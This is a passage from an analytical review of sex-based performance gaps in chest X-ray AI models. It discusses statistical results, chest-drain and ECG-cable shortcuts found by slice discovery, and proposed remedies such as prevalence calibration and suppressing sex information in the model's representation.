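| Dataset | Patients in test set | Models tested | Significant difference in AUROC | Significant difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 11,179 | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 9,810 | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| NIH | 2,797 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| PadChest | 13,438 | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | Unknown (3,000 images) | 90 | 0 | 36 |

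VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Vietnam, has no patient identifiers, so the group had to resample its images. In PadChest, the seven significant AUROC differences for an enlarged heart were between 0.023 and 0.036, all in favour of women.

The differences in false positive rate look like those in the threshold example, where one group's scores are higher overall. The sex with the lower false positive rate also had more missed cases in 102 of 117 models on MIMIC-CXR and in 87 on CheXpert. Chance alone would produce about 59. A lower false positive rate therefore usually didn't mean a model was better for that sex.

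These results also put a rough limit on how large a sex gap anatomy alone could create in every hospital. When the group averaged the size of the gap in AUROC across hospitals, it was not significant for any of the 117 models. The threshold for significance was typically about 0.035 before correcting for the number of tests. If anatomy created a gap well above that in every hospital, the group would probably have detected it, but they could have missed a smaller one.

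Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance. The warning applies especially to NIH, the dataset with the large gap in the 2023 study. Its test set had about a fifth as many patients as PadChest's, so a gap had to be larger to be statistically significant. The smaller test set may also partly explain why NIH showed no significant difference in false positive rate.

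Rafferty and Rajan, by contrast, found that models ranked men's images better in every dataset they compared by sex. The AUROC was 0.933 for men and 0.901 for women on NIH, and 0.958 for men and 0.913 for women on PadChest, in addition to the gap of 0.055 on CheXpert. They link the disparities to under-representation, but the models did worse on women's images even in PadChest, where these were 52.9% of the total.

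These gaps are uncertain. Rafferty and Rajan report one model per dataset, without confidence intervals, and average over six labels that include some very rare diseases. Their PadChest data contained only 48 images of pneumothorax, so a test set with a tenth of the data would have held about five, divided between men and women. Pneumothorax counts for a sixth of the average, so a difference of 0.27 in that disease alone would produce the whole PadChest gap of 0.045. With so few cases, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The CheXpert test set was larger but still had only about 490 images of women across all six labels. Lotfinia and colleagues' test is more reliable evidence of whether ranking gaps are widespread.

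The study by Lotfinia and colleagues doesn't refute the pneumothorax gap on the NIH dataset. They trained their classifiers on images pooled from several datasets and tested them on all of a patient's images, whereas Weng and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on one image per patient, preferably one showing disease. Either difference could change the size of a gap. Larrazabal and colleagues had also found the NIH gap with another sampling method, so it does not depend on how Weng's group chose images. But both groups used the same collection of patients, so their agreement cannot show that pneumothorax is harder to detect in women elsewhere.

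## Do chest drains and other shortcuts explain the gap?

The breast tissue experiments did not explain the pneumothorax gap. Olesen and colleagues looked for a cause using a method called slice discovery, and their main candidate was chest drains. Earlier studies had found that models use drains as a shortcut for pneumothorax, and Olesen and colleagues linked this shortcut to sex.

### How slice discovery works

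Datasets rarely record whether an X-ray shows a drain, so nobody can simply look up how a model performs on such images. Slice discovery finds groups of images on which a model does badly without anyone having to name the common feature first. (A "slice" here is a group of similar images, not a cross-section of the body.) Olesen and colleagues applied their version to CNNs trained on CheXpert and NIH, with one image per patient. It has four steps:

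1. Take the model's representation of each image, which is the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The model computes its score from these numbers alone, so they must reflect any feature that it uses.
2. Compress the list to 128 numbers. The group added a small layer for this and trained it to predict the disease, so that it would keep the information that matters for the prediction.
3. Cluster the images with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The group clustered images with and without the disease separately, so each cluster contains only one type of error.
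4. Rank the clusters by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's probability of disease and *y* is 1 for a diseased case and 0 for a healthy one.

A lower Brier score is better. A diseased image adds a squared error of 0.01 if the model gives it a 0.9 probability of disease, and 0.49 if the model gives it 0.3. The score needs no decision threshold. Unlike the AUROC, it can also be calculated for a cluster where everyone has the disease.

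Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, object that networks learn to ignore differences in sharpness or noise, so the method may miss image problems that harm performance but don't show up in the representation. They instead clustered images by their mix of coarse and fine detail, and AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups. The objection is weaker for shortcuts, because a model cannot use a drain that its representation does not encode.

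A badly classified slice may also have nothing to do with sex. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes slices of a CheXpert-based dataset with accuracy below 60%, compared with about 90% for most slices. The low-accuracy slices did not correspond to patients' sex, age or ethnicity. To explain a sex gap, researchers must also show that the feature that lowers accuracy in such slices affects men and women differently.

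### Do models really look for the drain?

Olesen and colleagues found that models gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to images with drains. This was true in both datasets, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Brier scores were worse for patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, and for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. (One sentence in the paper describes the worst slices the other way round, which is probably a slip.)

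Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, provide evidence against the alternative explanation that drains mark cases in which the escaped air is easier to see. In the dataset they used, the outline of each pneumothorax is known. Drains were present in 77% of the quarter of cases with the smallest pneumothoraces and 71% of the quarter with the largest, so they did not indicate a large pneumothorax.

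The group then tested eight pretrained models on the smallest cases, with a simple classifier on top of each. The best model detected 97% of the cases with a drain, but no model did better than guessing on those without one. When the task was to outline the air, even the best model did poorly, and it did slightly worse on images with drains. The air was therefore no easier to locate in those images, so the drain itself probably explains the high detection rate.

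### How drains could favour men in one dataset and women in another

Olesen and colleagues report how often drains appear:

| | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| NIH, no pneumothorax | unknown | unknown |

As an illustration, imagine a model that sees only drains. It gives every image with a drain the same high score and every other image the same low score. Let *d* be the share of diseased patients with a drain and *h* the share of patients without the disease who have one. In a random pair of one diseased and one healthy patient, the model is right if only the diseased patient has a drain, which has probability *d*(1 − *h*). It is wrong if only the healthy patient has one, with probability *h*(1 − *d*). All other pairs are ties and count as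 half, so:

*AUROC = 0.5 + (d − h)/2*

On CheXpert, this gives about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. Drains are equally common in men and women with pneumothorax, but among patients without it, they are more common in men, so a drain is a less reliable clue in men. On NIH, the result would be about 0.03 higher for men than for women if drains were equally common in men and women without pneumothorax.

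Both directions match the gaps Weng and colleagues found. The calculation also fits their result that the large gap depended on the test set, not the training set, since a model can learn about drains from either dataset.

However, the match on NIH depends on the unknown drain rates. Men's predicted advantage would disappear if, among patients without pneumothorax, drains were 6.7 percentage points more common in men than in women. On CheXpert that difference was 8.3 points. If NIH were similar, the calculation would predict a slight advantage for women, the opposite of the observed gap. The calculation also predicts gaps of similar size in the two datasets, but Weng and colleagues found a large one only on NIH.

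### What happened when drains were balanced

Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert. They trained models on ten random splits of the data and measured AUROC for each sex in two kinds of test set, one with the natural frequency of drains and one with drains equally common in men and women. The sex difference was significant in the first kind (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

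This is more direct evidence than the earlier studies offer for any cause, because the group changed the suspected cause and the gap changed too. But they balanced drains only on CheXpert, where the gap had been small. They lacked the drain labels to do the same on NIH, whose large gap prompted the search. The test therefore supports drains as a cause of the gap on CheXpert, but it does not show that they explain the gap on NIH.

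The CheXpert result is uncertain. Only 972 images had drain labels, so the group must have tested all ten models on the same small pool, and the p-values are weak evidence about other patients. The remaining gap could also be real even though it was not statistically significant. The group reports no confidence interval for that gap or for how much the original gap shrank.

Balancing drains may also have changed the mix of illnesses. Doctors use drains to remove fluid as well as air, so the health of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax probably differs from that of other patients. Olesen and colleagues noticed that patients in the best and worst slices differed in their other illnesses. They call this another possible explanation for the gap but did not explore it.

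The drain labels have errors too, since many come from non-experts. Eriksen and Damgaard, two data science students, labelled drains in about 3,500 NIH images for their master's thesis. Olesen and colleagues note that experts and non-experts agreed well, but that two studies found significantly different drain frequencies among NIH patients with pneumothorax. Some of the labelling also excluded images that annotators disagreed on, and those may be the hardest ones.

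### ECG cables: a shortcut without a known link to sex

Olesen and colleagues repeated the analysis for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung. When they looked at the best and worst slices, they noticed the cables of heart monitors (ECG cables). They labelled 100 images from each slice themselves:

| | Best slice with cables | Worst slice with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

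The model did well when cables and disease went together and badly when they did not, as we would expect if it used cables as a shortcut. But cables could also be a sign of other differences, since patients on a heart monitor tend to be sicker and are more often X-rayed in bed. The group did not balance cables as they had balanced drains.

They also did not report how common cables are in men and women. The 400 labelled images can't be used to estimate this, because they come from slices chosen for unusually good or bad performance. In the abstract, they nevertheless attribute the sex gap to differences in how common "these shortcut features" are, which would include cables. In the introduction, they say only that cables "may explain" the disparity in atelectasis. The evidence supports a possible cable shortcut but does not yet connect it to the sex gap.

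### Drains in models that learn from reports

Newer models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports still have this problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on two sets of NIH images, one in which every patient with pneumothorax had a chest drain and one in which none did. Five models scored higher on the set with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of ranking that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The sixth had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset.

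Sex gaps in these models were fairly small. This is consistent with the drain explanation, because even a strong shortcut creates no sex gap if it is equally useful in men and women. The comparison is also indirect, since the group measured sex gaps on MIMIC-CXR and the effect of drains on NIH data.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, one of the six models, on NIH images with and without drains. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, with no notable difference between men and women. The small difference between the two scores is not good evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains, because the group appears to have split the healthy images by drain status as well, and a drain can't help a model rank a diseased image above a healthy one if both show a drain. The lack of a notable sex gap is more relevant. It agrees with Lotfinia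 and colleagues' result on NIH and suggests that the sex gap on that dataset does not appear in every model.

The study also shows why the missing drain rates on NIH are hard to estimate. Sourget and colleagues had trained a detector on drain labels from patients with pneumothorax and applied it to everyone else. It labelled about 46% of the test images without pneumothorax as showing a drain, roughly twice the rate for men on CheXpert. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

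### Why the cause decides the remedy

Collecting more images of women can help if the training data contain too few, but a model could learn the drain shortcut from those images too. Developers can also force a model to perform equally well on both sexes without knowing what causes the gap, but Ganz and colleagues warned that this may work only by making the model worse for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that, in the extreme case, a model that guesses for everyone is perfectly fair but has no diagnostic use.

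If chest drains cause the sex gap, the goal should be to make the model less dependent on drains rather than to close the gap itself. A model could have the same AUROC for men and women and still miss pneumothorax in untreated patients of both sexes.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, tried this with an AI coding agent. A clinician told the agent that drains might be a shortcut. The agent trained a drain detector and used it to label the NIH training images. The agent then trained a pneumothorax model on a more balanced mix of drains and disease, and penalised the model for encoding whether a drain was present. The correlation between the model's predictions and drains, adjusted for the true diagnosis, fell from 0.53 to 0.07.

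AUROC rose in all five test datasets on images without drains, which come from the patients who most need a diagnosis. On images from a hospital in Nagoya, for example, it rose from 0.701 to 0.898. The model still caught only 55% of cases in patients who already had a drain, and the agent's user guide warns against using it for them. The group evaluated the remedy by drain status but not by sex, so its effect on a sex gap is unknown.

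### Correcting the score instead of the model

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose a simpler remedy based on calibration. Petersen coauthored the drain study, but Feragen was not involved in this paper. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of the patients with a score of 0.70 have the disease. If pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains in the training data, a calibrated model gives those patients higher scores. Where drains are a weaker clue, its scores will be too high for patients with drains and too low for the rest.

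Their method adjusts the scores as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. Suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have pneumothorax. A patient with a drain scores 0.75, which is the average risk for that group, so nothing else in the image points to the disease and the corrected score is 0.50. A patient without a drain scores 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. Those are twice the group's odds of 1 to 3, so the rest of the image points to disease. The corrected odds are 2 to 1, a score of 0.67, so the untreated patient now ranks above the one with a drain.

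Kina and Petersen tested this on CheXpert with training data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases and 25% of other cases had a drain. On images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer (pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without pneumothorax), a standard CNN had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. Correcting the CNN's scores without retraining it raised the AUROC to 0.73. The network had therefore learned useful signs of pneumothorax, but drains had outweighed them in the final score.

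AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where the shortcut gives the right answer. This loss matters less than it seems, because much of the original performance came from spotting drains. But the correction can go too far. With MedImageInsight, a pretrained model, AUROC after correction was 0.89 on images where drains mislead and 0.73 on images where they help.

Each test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so the corrected figure of 0.73 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, which is small compared with the improvement of 0.50. Using the method in practice requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The group's own drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so relying on it would sometimes lead to the wrong correction. Kina and Petersen give no results by sex.

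### Should a model be unable to tell men from women?

Another possible remedy is to remove information about sex from the model's representation. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), Petersen, Ferrante, Feragen (the senior author) and colleagues argue against requiring this. If nobody can infer sex from the representation, the model must diagnose the disease in the same share of men and women, so it must make mistakes when the disease is more common in one sex. For example, if 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

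A weaker requirement is to hide sex only among patients with the same diagnosis, which allows the disease to be more common in one sex. Petersen and colleagues object that this still erases real differences. If one sex tends to have more severe disease, or images that are harder to read, the model's confidence should reflect that. Forcing the representations to match may require the model to treat similar patients differently because of their sex. They conclude that hiding demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

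Hiding sex would also be a poor remedy for the drain shortcut. A model that relies only on drains doesn't need information about a patient's sex, but it still has a sex gap whenever drains are a better indicator of disease in one sex.

Three years later, Feragen coauthored a system that does suppress information about sex, described in *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (Parikh and Feragen, 2026). They built it for a competition that scored entries on the average of their performance for men and women. The system sorts CT scans into healthy, COVID-19 and two types of lung cancer. While it learns the diagnoses, a second classifier is trained to predict sex from its representation, and a gradient reversal layer adjusts the representation to make that harder.

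Parikh and Feragen's method does not directly contradict the 2023 paper, which rejects strict invariance but allows that milder pressure against encoding sex "may prove beneficial" if developers tune it carefully. Their method applies pressure without guaranteeing that sex becomes undetectable. Still, the earlier warning applies, because sex is informative about the diagnosis in this dataset. Of the 109 scans with squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two cancers, 91 are from men. The layer pushes against sex information in general, not just within each diagnosis.

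Parikh and Feragen credit the layer with closing the sex gap. Averaged over five validation rounds, the F1 score was 0.691 for women and 0.679 for men. But the gap changed direction between rounds. In one round the score was 0.743 for men and 0.634 for women, and in another it was 0.565 for men and 0.709 for women. The dataset has only 18 women with squamous cell carcinoma, so each round can have included only a handful, and a few scans could shift the women's score a lot. The comparison of the system with and without the layer is only descriptive. The system also oversampled women with this cancer, so the results do not show whether hiding sex helped.
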